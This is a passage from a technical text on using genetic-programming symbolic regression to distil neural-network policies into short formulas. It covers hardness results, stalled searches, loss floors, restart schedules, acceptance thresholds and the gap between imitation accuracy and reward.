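This proof covers only sums, but it holds because a method that solves every symbolic regression problem must also solve those that permit only addition. It doesn't settle whether the problem remains hard for a fixed, richer set of operators. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object to the restriction to sums in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph* and offer an alternative proof, which is less convincing. They express symbolic regression as a search for a certain kind of tree in a graph, which is NP-hard for graphs in general. To prove hardness, they would have to show how to turn every such graph problem into a symbolic regression problem, but they only explain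 how to turn symbolic regression problems into graph problems.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The subset-sum problem is hard only when the numbers are very large, since otherwise a program can work out which totals up to the target are reachable. A teacher policy may have only three inputs and thousands of recorded rows, and a small remaining loss is usually acceptable, so the theorem doesn't imply that such a policy is hard to imitate.

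Convergence also concerns computing time rather than data. *Sample Complexity of Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that people often confuse the two. The number of rows needed to rank expressions reliably depends mainly on how strongly the expressions can amplify small changes in their inputs, and much less on how many expressions there are. A teacher network can label as many rows as needed, so computing time is usually the tighter limit.

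### Running times on toy problems

One can also analyse how long a specific algorithm takes on a specific problem. Durrett, Neumann and O'Reilly (2010) started this work for genetic programming in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Simple Genetic Programming On Two Problems Modeling Isolated Program Semantics*. Their algorithm, the (1+1) GP, has a population of one. In each step it makes one or more random changes, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces a leaf, and keeps the new expression if it is at least as good as the old one.

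In the ORDER problem, the leaves are $n$ variables and their negations. The score is the number of variables that appear before their negations when the leaves are read from left to right, so the program never has to compute the expression's output. The expected number of evaluations is at most proportional to $n\,T_{\max}$, where $T_{\max}$ is the largest size the tree reaches. If the size limit is proportional to $n$, this bound is proportional to $n^2$.

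Lissovoi and Oliveto cover later results for formulas with real inputs and outputs. Suppose the target is again true only when all $n$ variables are true, but the program now scores candidates on all $2^n$ possible rows and can use only the operator "and". Each new variable improves the score, so the number of search steps is proportional to $n\log n$. For ten variables, the simplest version needs about 86 mutations on average.

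If the leaves also include negated variables, the same search almost certainly fails for large $n$. An expression that contains both $x_1$ and "not $x_1$" is always false, so with ten variables it is wrong on only one of the 1,024 rows. Once the search reaches such an expression, the score gives almost no guidance towards the target. The formula "always ahead" was a similar trap in the corridor example.

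Parity, which is whether the number of true variables is odd or even, is harder still. A parity formula that leaves out any variable agrees with the target on exactly half of the rows. A formula with nine of the ten correct variables therefore scores no better than a formula with one, and the expected search time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

More recent work allows richer operators and other program structures. *(1+1) Genetic Programming With Functionally Complete Instruction Sets Can Evolve Boolean Conjunctions and Disjunctions with Arbitrarily Small Error* (2023) studies operators that can express every true-or-false function. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (2026) analyses programs stored as a network of nodes instead of a tree. For the target that is true only when all $n$ variables are true, it proves an upper bound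 on the runtime proportional to $nD^4$, where $D$, the number of nodes, must be at least $n-1$.

These results concern problems much simpler than imitating a network. The targets are true-or-false functions or simple patterns of leaves, there are no constants to fit, and most of the algorithms keep only one expression at a time and don't use crossover. Lissovoi and Oliveto list symbolic regression, populations and crossover among subjects for future research. Durrett and colleagues consider guarantees for genetic programming in general "arguably impossible in most cases". The toy problems are more useful for understanding how a search gets stuck.

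### Why real runs stall

Selection can eliminate the variety in a population within a few generations. If all offspring in gplearn were exact copies, the best of 1,000 expressions would make up about 2% of the next generation and win 33% of that generation's tournaments. One generation later it would win more than 99.9%. Crossover and mutation slow this loss, but crossover between near copies mostly rearranges the same parts. At gplearn's default rates, only about 2% of new expressions come from the mutations that can bring in new material.

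Scoring every generation on the same rows can make this worse. Lissovoi and Oliveto relay a warning that the whole population may descend from one early program that did well on some of the rows but can't fit the rest. Drawing new rows for each comparison is one remedy, but scores are then no longer comparable between generations.

Runs also stall when an improvement takes several steps that don't help individually. In MAJORITY, the other problem that Durrett and colleagues studied, a variable counts if it appears in the tree at least as often as its negation. If the negation appears three more times than the variable, no single insertion, deletion or replacement can make the variable count. A search that makes one change at a time and accepts only improvements can therefore never fix it, but one that also accepts ties can get there by chance. Accepting ties also helped in the analysis of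 programs stored as networks of nodes. With the minimum number of nodes, the upper bound is of order $n^5$ when the search accepts ties, compared with a lower bound of order $n^6$ for a variant that doesn't.

Poor constants have the same effect, as the form $p\times x_1-x_2$ showed in the worked example.

With bloat, many mutations fall on parts that don't affect the output. But a strict preference for short expressions can also stall the search. Lissovoi and Oliveto describe a variant of MAJORITY in which a variable counts only if its copies outnumber its negations by some margin greater than one. The first extra copy makes the tree larger without raising the score, so a program that breaks ties in favour of the smaller tree rejects it and will probably never reach the margin. Without this tie-break, the search finds the solution in polynomial time. In another variant, extra copies of variables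 that already count keep adding to the score, and the tree grows until it is almost impossible to make the remaining variables count. A preference for short trees prevents this.

### The loss floor

If the teacher isn't in the permitted set, even a perfect search leaves some loss. Let $L_{\min}$ be the lowest loss of any permitted expression. The loss of a student $s$ is then

$$L(s)=L_{\min}+\big(L(s)-L_{\min}\big)$$

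A longer or better search can reduce only the part in brackets. The loss floor, $L_{\min}$, changes only if the permitted set, the inputs or the teacher changes. In the worked example, it is 0.0025 for five nodes without constants and 0 for nine nodes with suitable constants.

*Probabilistic Symbolic Regression for Equation Discovery via Operator-induced and Regularized Symbolic Forests* (2025) includes a theorem about fitting noisy data whose error bound contains a similar quantity, a term for how closely expressions of a given complexity can approximate the true function. If the true function is itself an expression of complexity $S_0$, this term is zero at complexity $S_0$ and above. A network's exact formula is far too long to read, so for most networks the floor at readable sizes is probably above zero.

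It is often unclear how much of an experiment's loss is due to the floor. Dhar and colleagues attribute the poor fit of their formulas to the networks being much less smooth than short formulas. On Californian house prices, the ordinary network had an average Jacobian norm of 35, compared with 0.63 for a formula fitted directly to the data. On a concrete-strength dataset, the gap was much smaller (4.2 against 1.9), yet the direct formula did worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.10 against 0.43 on house prices. These formulas didn't imitate the networks, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that smoothness isn't the only obstacle. Dhar and colleagues also ran short searches, which may be another.

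### Telling a stalled search from a floor

Finding a better expression within the size limit proves that a search had stalled. If several runs with the same settings end at different losses, all but the best must have stalled. Runs that end at the same loss may have stalled too. If each run had a 10% chance of getting below that loss, there would still be a 12% chance that 20 runs all failed to do so. A shared final loss is therefore only weak evidence that no expression within the size limit can do better.

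For small expressions, one can find the lowest possible loss by trying them all, as Kronberger and colleagues did for pipe friction. For larger ones, it helps to raise the size limit or add an operator and search again. A sharp drop in the loss suggests that the old set of formulas was too small, especially if the new formula can't be rewritten within the old limits. The drop isn't conclusive, because a larger set may also make it easier to find formulas that the old set already contained.

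Running the search on a known formula tests it more directly. The experimenter replaces the network with a formula from the permitted set, records the formula's outputs on the same inputs and runs the search with the same settings. The lowest achievable loss is now zero, so any remaining loss comes from the search.

Mundhenk, Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Regression via Neural-Guided Genetic Programming Population Seeding*, ran such tests on twelve standard formulas, 100 times each. Genetic programming alone recovered the planted formula in 60.1% of runs on average. Their own method, in which a neural network supplies the starting populations, recovered it in 91.4%. Some of the results were:

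| Planted formula | Genetic programming alone | With starting populations from a network |
|---|---|---|
| $x^6+x^5+x^4+x^3+x^2+x$ | 100% | 100% |
| $\sin(x^2)\cos(x)-1$ | 45% | 100% |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 5% | 100% |
| $\log(x+1)+\log(x^2+1)$ | 0% | 97% |
| $x^4-x^3+\tfrac12y^2-y$ | 0% | 0% |

A formula's length is a poor guide here to how hard it is to find. The sixth-degree polynomial is long, but the search found it every time, probably because each added power improves the fit. The square root looks short, but Mundhenk and colleagues' example operators include neither a root nor constants. One way to write it with them is $\exp\big(\tfrac{x}{x+x}\times\log x\big)$, which has nine nodes, most of them in parts that are of little use alone.

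The last row shows why agreement between searches doesn't prove there is a floor. None of the six methods that Mundhenk and colleagues compared found this formula in any of 100 runs. Arithmetic can express it, with $\tfrac12$ written as $y\div(y+y)$, so the floor was zero and all these searches had stalled.

*Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* tests whether a search can recover a known program that swings a pendulum upright and balances it. The teacher was written by hand from the functions and constants the search was allowed to use. The search is local rather than genetic and tries small edits to the current program. By iteration 10 it had not recovered the teacher's program, but the program it had found could swing the pendulum up from any starting position. The paper suggests that some regions of the state space had too few observations.

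For a network with two hidden layers of 24 units, the same procedure took four iterations to find a short formula that solved the task. By iteration 56 it had found a program of 121 tokens that resembled the network more closely but performed only slightly better. The remaining difference is not necessarily a floor, because the planted test showed that this search can leave a difference even when the floor is zero. The comparison isn't perfect, though, because the short formula contains an exponential and a cosine, which are missing from the published list of permitted functions.

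A planted test has to compare functions, not their written forms. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) points out that a formula can have many equivalent forms of the same complexity, so a search may return a different form from the planted one. For example, $x_1-(x_2-x_1)$ and $(x_1+x_1)-x_2$ are the same function with five nodes each. Algebra can confirm that two forms are equivalent, and evaluating them on fresh inputs can show that they aren't. Zero loss on the recorded rows doesn't prove equivalence, as the formula with 35 missing variables showed.

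If the planted formula is much simpler than the network, the search may recover it and still stall on the network. The formula that the search returned for the network is convenient to plant because it has a realistic size and outputs similar to the network's, but it may be easier to find than other formulas of the same size because the search has already found it once. Planting several formulas with different structures makes the test fairer.

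## Restarts and acceptance thresholds

When a search stalls, the program can discard the population and start again from a new random one. This loses the run's progress, so it helps only if a new population is more likely to succeed than the old one. Restarting also requires a definition of success, usually an acceptance threshold, which is the score an expression must reach before the program keeps it as a result.

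### Why short runs can beat long ones

Suppose a run succeeds with probability $p$. Then $R$ independent runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^R$, so at least one of them succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^R$$

For this to be at least $z$, the number of runs must be

$$R=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(1-z)}{\ln(1-p)}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With $p=0.20$ and $z=0.99$ the fraction is 20.6, so 21 runs are enough.

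Longer runs succeed more often, but they also cost more. Koza's measure of computational effort combines the two. It is the number of expressions the program must evaluate to succeed with probability $z$, at the best run length:

$$\min_g\ M\,(g+1)\,R(g)$$

Here $M$ is the population size, $g$ is the number of generations per run, and the extra 1 stands for the initial population. Suppose 20% of runs have succeeded by generation 50 and 35% by generation 200. With a population of 1,000 and a target of 99%, the costs are:

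| Generations per run | Chance of success | Runs needed | Expressions evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 21 | 1.07 million |
| 200 | 0.35 | 11 | 2.21 million |

The short runs need about half as much computation per success. Of every 100 runs, 80 have not succeeded by generation 50, and 15 of those 80 succeed by generation 200, so a run that has failed by generation 50 has a 19% chance of succeeding in the next 150 generations. Three new runs of 50 generations each would use the same 150 generations and have a $1-0.8^3$, or 49%, chance of at least one success.

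The table treats all expressions as taking the same time to evaluate. *A field guide to genetic programming*, a textbook, estimates computing time as the product of the number of runs, generations per run, population size, average expression size and number of rows. Bloat makes expressions larger late in a run, so late generations usually take longer than early ones, and short runs save more time than the table shows.

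The value of $p$ must be specific to the teacher being imitated. Six runs would give a 99% chance of success if $p$ were 60.1%, the average for the planted formulas, but that is more runs than the easy formulas need and almost certainly too few for the one with two logarithms, which genetic programming alone never found.

### When restarting wastes progress

Suppose instead that only 2% of runs have succeeded by generation 50, and still 35% by generation 200. A 99% chance of at least one success now takes 228 short runs, which evaluate 11.6 million expressions, over five times as many as the long runs. This might happen if a good formula for the teacher needs several parts that the search can only find one after another.

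Restarting helps if a run's chance of success in the next generation falls as the run gets older. If that chance rises, restarting throws away the most productive part of the run. If it stays the same, restarting only adds the work of building and scoring another random population.

In genetic programming, the chance of finding a solution usually seems to fall as a run continues. *A field guide to genetic programming* puts the typical limit at 10 to 50 generations, because the early generations are the most productive and a solution that hasn't appeared by then is unlikely to appear in a reasonable time. *When short runs beat long runs* (Luke, 2001) compared one long run with several short ones of the same total length. In two of three problems, several shorter runs made more sense once the long run exceeded a certain length.

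Stopping a run too early is also a risk. Olson (2013), in *Evolution isn't over until you click stop*, describes evolving simulated animals to study why they act in groups, and nearly drawing a wrong conclusion because the runs were too short. Olson needed to know where evolution would end up, whereas someone imitating a network needs only one formula that is good enough. Stopping early is therefore less risky for them, unless they draw conclusions from runs that failed.

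### Schedules for an unknown success rate

Before the first run, nobody knows how $p$ depends on the number of generations. The theory of restarts addresses this problem for Las Vegas algorithms, which take a random amount of time but always give a correct answer when they finish. The theory therefore applies to genetic search only if the acceptance threshold reliably identifies good formulas.

*On Universal Restart Strategies* defines a restart strategy as a sequence of time limits $(t_1,t_2,t_3,\dots)$. The program runs for $t_1$ steps, starts afresh for $t_2$ steps if it has not succeeded, and so on. If the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to repeat a single well-chosen limit. According to *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023), the lowest achievable expected time is, up to a constant factor,

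$$\ell^{*}\approx\min_{q}\frac{Q(q)}{q}$$

where $Q(q)$ is the time by which a fraction $q$ of runs have succeeded. In the first example, the two run lengths give $50/0.20=250$ generations and $200/0.35=571$, so the short runs win again.

If the distribution is unknown, one can use a schedule that Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published in 1993. Its time limits are multiples of some basic length:

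$$1,1,2,1,1,2,4,1,1,2,1,1,2,4,8,\dots$$

The first 15 runs include eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. The program therefore spends eight units of time on each length, so it spends a fair share of its time near the best length, whichever that is. With a basic length of ten generations, these 15 runs take 320 generations in total and the longest takes 80.

Luby and colleagues proved that the expected time is at most proportional to $\ell^{*}\log\ell^{*}$, so not knowing the distribution increases this time by only a logarithmic factor. *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which uses restarts to plan robot movements, notes that this bound is tight in the worst case.

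Experience with similar problems can reduce this overhead. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) computes a single schedule for a set of problems whose running times may differ. Imitation often involves such sets. Sharan and colleagues, for example, distilled five congestion-control networks, one for all conditions and four for narrower ranges of bandwidth, delay and loss. The four specialised trees closely resembled the general one, differing mostly in their numerical values, so running times recorded for the general network would probably have been a useful guide to scheduling restarts for the others.

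### Stagnation rules and portfolios

A stagnation rule restarts the search when it stops improving, however long it has run. The genetic search of Wang and colleagues draws a new random population if fitness has not improved for 100 generations. Each generation adds 256 new formulas, so the search tries 25,600 formulas without improvement before it restarts. At the time limit, which Wang and colleagues varied from 5 seconds to 45 minutes, it returns the best formula from all the populations.

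They don't specify whether a new population has to improve on its own best formula or on the best formula of all populations so far. In the second case, a new population has only 100 generations to overtake a formula that an earlier one may have refined for much longer, so the program might discard a population that is still improving steadily. Comparing each population only with its own best formula avoids this.

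A run can also go a long time without improving even though it isn't stuck. If each generation has a 2% chance of producing a better formula, there is a 13% chance that 100 generations in a row will produce none. Waiting 200 generations before restarting reduces this chance to 2%, but doubles the time spent on populations that really are stuck.

Wang and colleagues also ran a portfolio of four copies of the search with different random seeds and kept the fittest result. If each copy has a 20% chance of finding a good formula, the portfolio has a 59% chance. On four processors, the portfolio takes no longer than a single search, but it uses four times the computation, which is three hours per agent at the 45-minute limit. A single search with a three-hour limit might do about as well, because it would restart whenever it stagnated.

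### Restarts that keep some memory

An ordinary restart also discards any evidence about which kinds of expression look promising. Mundhenk and colleagues keep some of it in a small recurrent network, which generates expressions one symbol at a time. The network generates a starting population, and genetic programming improves it for a set number of generations. The program then trains the network on the best results and on the network's own expressions, and the network generates the next starting population. This cycle repeats until the program has tried two million expressions.

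They tested the method on 37 planted formulas, with 25 runs for each, and also replaced the trained network with simpler sources of starting populations. The percentages of runs that recovered the formula were:

| Source of starting populations | All 37 | 12 standard formulas | 3 ratios of polynomials | 22 new formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 74.9% | 92.3% | 33.3% | 71.1% |
| Network that never trains | 66.0% | 90.7% | 17.3% | 59.1% |
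| Random expressions | 63.6% | 88.7% | 2.7% | 58.2% |

Most of the success comes from plain random restarts. Training the network adds 9 points over leaving it untrained, and the gain is largest on ratios of polynomials, which random restarts almost never recover. The best results came with 10 to 25 generations between restarts. Mundhenk and colleagues expected longer formulas to need more generations, since they take more changes to assemble.

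Their results show less clearly how much restarts help compared with a single long run. On the standard formulas, genetic programming with random restarts had a recovery rate of 88.7%, against the 60.1% reported for genetic programming alone. But the version with restarts also used a wider mix of mutations and banned some nested functions, and one of its twelve formulas was made easier by a wider range of inputs. That change can explain at most 8 points of the gap, because it affects only one formula in twelve. Removing the extra mutations and the bans lowered the full method's recovery rate on these formulas by just 1 point. Restarts are therefore a plausible reason for much of the gap, though other settings may also have differed.

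### Thresholds for a finished expression

Sharan and colleagues restart the search if the tree of rules fails to converge or doesn't meet their threshold, but they don't report the threshold's value, the score it applies to or the number of restarts. Without these details, readers can't estimate how often the search succeeds or tell whether the published tree was typical or a rare success.

Some programs also use a threshold to end a run early. gplearn stops when an expression reaches a set score, by default a perfect one. PySR lets the user set a condition on both loss and complexity, such as a loss below $10^{-6}$ with fewer than ten nodes. The limit on nodes keeps the search from stopping at a long formula when it might still find a short one.

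PySR chooses a formula from the Pareto front using a score that compares the formulas with one another. It always selects one, even if all of them imitate the teacher badly, so the score can't replace an acceptance threshold, which can reject the whole front.

### Closing a branch in SymbolicPCC

While it builds a tree, SymbolicPCC also decides leaf by leaf whether a branch is finished. It judges each leaf by the recorded rows that satisfy the conditions above it. Sharan and colleagues set out the next move in a table, which amounts to this:

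| The teacher's actions on the leaf's rows | Depth of the leaf | Next move | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the same | Any | Assign their mean and close the leaf | 1 |
| Varied | Below the limit | Split the leaf with a randomly guessed condition | $p_1$ |
| Varied | Below the limit | Assign a default action | $1-p_1$ |
| Varied | At the limit | Run a genetic search on the leaf's rows | $p_2$ |
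| Varied | At the limit | Assign a default action | $p_3$ |
| Varied | At the limit | Delete a subtree on the path to the root and regrow it | $1-p_2-p_3$ |

The program measures variation by entropy. If $f_a$ is the share of rows with action $a$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_a f_a\log_2 f_a$$

$H$ is 0 when all the actions are the same and 1 when two actions are equally common. The leaf closes if $H$ is below a threshold, whose value Sharan and colleagues don't give.

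In the example of the cart in the square of corridors, the teacher drives ahead in 98% of the recorded rows and turns in the other 2%, so the entropy at the root is 0.14 bits. If the threshold is 0.1 bits, the root can't close yet, and the program tries the condition "fewer than 25 steps remain". Where the condition is false, the teacher always drives ahead, so that leaf closes. Where it is true, the teacher turns in one row out of 25, and the entropy rises to 0.24 bits. If the program then tries "no steps remain", both new leaves have an entropy of 0. The tree now has three closed leaves and matches the teacher's action in every recorded row.

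Most random guesses are less helpful. For example, the condition "more than one lane off the middle" is false in every recorded row, because the teacher always keeps to the middle. Splitting on it gives one new leaf all of the old leaf's rows and the other none. (The table doesn't cover leaves without rows, which have no mean action.) The useless split still uses up a level of depth. After enough such splits, the leaf reaches the depth limit, and the program can try other conditions higher up only by deleting a subtree.

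With a threshold of 0.2 bits, the root would have closed immediately. If a steering angle of 0° means driving ahead and 90° means turning, the tree would be the constant 1.8°, and the cart would crash at or before the first bend.

Entropy also doesn't measure how far apart the actions are. If the rare action were 0.1° instead of 90°, the entropy would still be 0.14 bits, but the squared error from using the mean would be 810,000 times smaller. Low entropy therefore doesn't guarantee low loss. For continuous actions such as changes in sending rate, the program must first group similar values, and finer groups give higher entropy. The table doesn't specify the groups.

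The program does not test leaves that it closes in other ways. It accepts whatever formula the genetic search returns for a leaf, and it assigns default actions exactly where the teacher's actions vary. It can detect a bad fit in these leaves only through the threshold for the whole tree.

The loop ends when no unfinished leaves remain or after a maximum number of steps. If it runs out of steps, some leaves may still have no action, which is probably what Sharan and colleagues mean by a tree that fails to converge.

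How often this happens depends on the probability of deletion. Suppose the depth limit is five and every branch reaches it, giving 32 leaves. If each leaf at the limit has a 10% chance of triggering a deletion, the tree is completed without any deletions only about 3% of the time. Each deletion starts at a random node on the path to the root, and if that node is the root itself, the program loses the whole tree and effectively restarts.

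As described earlier, the printed pseudo-code never assigns the default action at the depth limit. It also gets the other probabilities wrong. With $p_2=0.6$ and $p_3=0.3$, the table gives a 60% chance of a genetic search and a 10% chance of a deletion, but the pseudo-code gives 40% and 60%. A program that followed the pseudo-code would almost never complete a tree with 32 leaves at the depth limit.

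### Keeping a worse mutant in PySR

PySR can also apply an acceptance rule to single mutations. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, gives the probability that a mutant with loss $L^{*}$ replaces a copy of its parent with loss $L$. Apart from a further factor for complexity, it is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{L^{*}-L}{\alpha T}\right),\qquad T=1-\frac{k}{n_c}$$

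with $\alpha=0.1$. The number $T$ is called the temperature, by analogy with the slow cooling of metal, and $k$ counts the steps of a cycle with $n_c$ steps. If the mutant is better than its parent, the expression is above 1 and the program keeps the mutant. (The paper's running text calls a similar expression the probability of rejection, which doesn't match its algorithm.)

In the worked example with four recorded rows, $x_1$ has a loss of 0.4525 and $x_1+x_1$ has 0.5025. A mutation from the first to the second makes the loss worse by 0.05, but it also creates a part that the good formula $(x_1+x_1)-x_2$ needs. Ignoring the complexity factor, the program keeps this mutant with these probabilities:

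| Temperature | Chance of keeping the mutant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |

Early in a cycle, the search can therefore pass through worse expressions on its way to better ones. Near the end, it accepts almost only improvements, and then the next cycle returns to a high temperature. These cycles let a stuck population escape without a restart, but they have no bearing on whether the final formula is good enough.

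### Setting the threshold

A threshold for finished expressions should at least exclude trivial ones. "Always ahead" agrees with the cart's teacher on 98% of its states, so a threshold of 95% would accept it. The threshold should be well above the score of the best constant formula, which is easy to compute. Wang and colleagues made this easier by leaving out agents whose most common action made up 90% or more of their actions on random observations, so a constant formula would score below about 90% on the remaining agents.

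The threshold must also be attainable. If the loss floor is 0.01, a program that restarts until the loss reaches 0.005 will never stop. Trial runs can help in choosing the threshold. Suppose that six of 20 runs end with a loss near 0.002 and the others end between 0.1 and 0.5. Any threshold in the gap separates the two groups. If the losses are spread evenly, there is no natural threshold, so it has to be based on the error that the intended use can tolerate. Using the best trial result as the threshold would require many runs. If only one run in 20 can match it, a 99% chance of success takes 90 runs.

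Small changes to the acceptance threshold can greatly change the number of runs needed. If 20% of runs reach an $R^2$ of 0.95 but only 2% reach 0.99, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one success from 21 to 228.

Whether to restart depends on both convergence and the threshold:

| | Reaches the threshold | Misses the threshold |
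|---|---|---|
| **Best loss has stopped falling** | Test the expression on fresh data | Restart; if many runs end at a similar loss, allow longer expressions or more operators, or relax the threshold |
| **Best loss is still falling** | Test it now, or continue if a better fit is worth the time | Continue, up to the run length at which a restart pays |

Sharan and colleagues restart in every case except the top left. That makes sense if "fails to converge" means that a tree has unfinished leaves, because such a tree can't be used. But restarting from a single expression that has passed the threshold and is still improving would discard a usable result.

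### Bad formulas that pass by luck

Restarts give bad formulas more chances as well as good ones. A formula that agrees with the teacher on 90% of all inputs has about a 2% chance of scoring 96% or more on 100 random rows. If each restart produces one such formula and the threshold is 96%, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx0.64$$

The program stops at the first formula that passes, so its record will show a single success with a score of at least 96%.

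The real risk on the search data is greater, because each run compares thousands of expressions on the same rows and returns the one that fits them best. Using more rows greatly reduces the risk. With 1,000 random rows instead of 100, a formula whose true agreement is 90% has almost no chance of reaching 96% by luck.

Acceptance should depend on rows that the search has not used. If a bad formula has a 2% chance of passing on the search rows and an independent 2% chance on fresh ones, it has a 0.04% chance of passing both tests. Over 50 restarts, the chance of accepting at least one bad formula is about 2% instead of 64%. Each candidate needs new held-out rows, because if the program tests 50 candidates on the same rows and keeps the first that passes, those rows have become part of the search.

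For a policy, the held-out data should consist of whole roll-outs. Neighbouring steps of a roll-out are usually very similar, so a step is hardly a fresh test if the search has already used the steps just before and after it.

Wang and colleagues recorded 1,024 random observations for each agent. They used 512 to run the search and choose among the four seeds, and measured accuracy on the other 512. Sharan and colleagues don't specify whether they applied their threshold to the same table they used for the search. If they did, a formula that passes it may still do poorly on new data, and the evidence that it doesn't has to come from their later tests on simulated and emulated links.

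### What repeated failure shows

If 20 runs all fail, it is tempting to conclude that no good formula exists. But the runs only limit how large $p$ can be. The largest $p$ that would still produce $R$ failures in a row 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^R=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/R}$$

For 20 runs this is 14%, for 100 runs 3% and for 300 runs 1%. No number of failures brings it to zero.

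Some success rates are far below these limits. Mundhenk and colleagues recovered one of their planted formulas in about 1 run in 25, and two others in about one run in every few hundred. At a rate of 1 in 300, 100 runs have a 72% chance of missing the formula, and a 99% chance of finding it requires 1,380 runs. The group's runs on the standard formulas took 4.4 minutes on average. At that speed, 1,380 runs would take about four days on one processor core, which is long but feasible.

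More runs don't help if the settings make success practically impossible, for example because the population always loses a variable the formula needs. Planting a known formula of similar size, as described in the last section, can show whether the search is able to find such formulas.

The threshold also determines what counts as a failure. Mundhenk and colleagues never recovered $x^4-x^3+\tfrac12y^2-y$ under their test, which required a formula algebraically equivalent to the planted one. But the best formula from 25 runs had a squared error of 0.014% of the variance (an $R^2$ of 0.9999). Someone who wanted a good imitation and set an $R^2$ threshold of 0.99 would have accepted it.

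## How well the recovered formulas imitate and perform

A formula can agree closely with a network on recorded inputs and still fail when it replaces the network as the controller. Detecting this requires measuring both the formula's agreement with the network and the reward it obtains as the controller.

### Imitation against reward

Hein and colleagues ran two kinds of genetic search on three control problems. For each problem, they trained networks on recorded data to predict the next state from the current state and action, then trained a teacher policy inside this learned model. One search looked for formulas that imitate the teacher on states from its roll-outs in the model. The other did not use the teacher and scored each candidate formula by the reward it earned when run in the model. They ran each search ten times and tested the resulting formulas on the original benchmark instead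 of the model.

The penalties below are total reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better:

| Problem | Teacher's penalty in the model | Formulas evolved for reward | Formulas evolved to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 41.0 | Median of 41.8 in the model from complexity 5 upwards | Almost as good on the benchmark |
| Cart-pole | 27.1 | Median of 27.5 or less in the model from complexity 13 upwards | Worse on the benchmark at almost every complexity, and much less consistent |
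| Industrial benchmark | 165.5 | Median worse than the teacher in the model, but better on the benchmark from complexity 11 upwards | "Complete performance breakdown" |

The mountain car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. It loses one point per time step until it reaches the top, and later steps count slightly less. If every start took equally long, penalties of 41.0 and 41.8 would correspond to about 63 and 65 steps. The best imitating formulas had a median regression error of 0.028. If this is a mean squared error, the typical error is 0.17 on actions between −1 and 1. That was accurate enough here, but the test is easy, since a formula consisting only of the car's velocity also gets it up the hill.

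The industrial benchmark is much harder. It simulates a plant with three controls, delayed effects and noise, and the policy receives six readings from each of the last 30 steps, or 180 inputs. One likely cause of the breakdown is that a network can spread its response over many similar past readings. A short formula can't copy that, but it may still control the plant well using one or two of them. Hein and colleagues also ran a separate imitation search for each control, so the loss didn't measure whether the three formulas worked together. The number of inputs can't be the whole explanation, because the reward search had the same inputs. The imitation search didn't lack candidates either, since its populations were ten times as large as the reward search's on all three problems and both searches ran for 1,000 generations.

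On the cart-pole and industrial benchmarks, formulas evolved to maximize reward beat the teacher network. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had exploited inaccuracies in the learned model, while short formulas were too restricted to do so. If so, the formulas evolved to imitate the network were at a further disadvantage, because their targets included its mistakes.

### Why a closer copy can be a worse policy

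Suppose a policy has to keep a quantity $x$ near zero, and without control $x$ grows by 20% per step:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+a_t$$

The teacher's action is $-0.3x$, so $x$ shrinks by 10% per step. Compare two students:

| | Action | $R^2$ against the teacher | $x$ after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | $-0.3x$ | 1 | $0.9x$ |
| Student A | $-0.19x$ | 0.87 | $1.01x$ |
| Student B | $-0.5x$ | 0.56 | $0.7x$ |

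The $R^2$ values assume that $x$ averages zero in the recorded data. An imitation search selects A, whose squared error is less than a third of B's. But a search for reward would select B, because it brings $x$ to zero faster than the teacher does, while under A $x$ grows by 1% per step and doubles in 70 steps.

More data would not help here, because A is the closer copy at every value of $x$. The problem arises because neither student is exact and the loss penalises errors in both directions equally, although only one direction makes the system unstable. Researchers call this an objective mismatch, since the search minimises one quantity while the user cares about another. Missing states are a separate problem, which DAgger addresses. The imitation searches of Hein and colleagues may have suffered from both problems, since they used only states from the teacher's own roll-outs.

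### Bringing reward back in

S-REINFORCE, a method by Dutta and colleagues, fits formulas while the network is still learning. The network trains for 2,000 episodes. From episode 400, the method runs a genetic search every ten episodes for a formula that matches the network's action probabilities in the latest episode. Between episodes 500 and 1,800, the formula chooses the actions in every tenth episode. The network learns from these episodes too, with a correction because the formula chose the actions.

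The table gives the mean reward and standard deviation over five random seeds:

| Task | With formulas | Same training without formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 198.1 ± 2.2 | 188.6 ± 8.1 |
| Two-link pendulum | −109.9 ± 46.0 | −161.5 ± 102.0 |
| Lunar lander | −274.9 ± 83.4 | −294.7 ± 66.5 |

With five seeds, the difference on the lander could easily be chance. The rewards also appear to come from the network's actions, because the formula no longer chooses actions after episode 1,800. They suggest that formulas can help a network learn, but don't measure how well a formula performs in the network's place. The mismatch also remains, because each search still minimises the distance from the network.

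In PROPEL, reward changes the teacher itself. Verma, Le and colleagues, in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), start from the observation that a program distilled from a finished network can perform far worse than the network, which they call a distillation gap. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the current program $\pi$ fixed and add a neural correction $f$, so that the policy is $h(s)=\pi(s)+\lambda f(s)$. Train $f$ to increase the reward.
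2. Search for a new program that imitates $h$, and return to step 1.

The teacher therefore stays close to what a program can express, and each imitation step has to capture only a limited change. If student A were the current program, the first step would produce a teacher that pushes harder against $x$, and the second would be a search for a program that does the same. Inexact imitation can still lose the improvement from the first step, and PROPEL's theoretical analysis includes this error.

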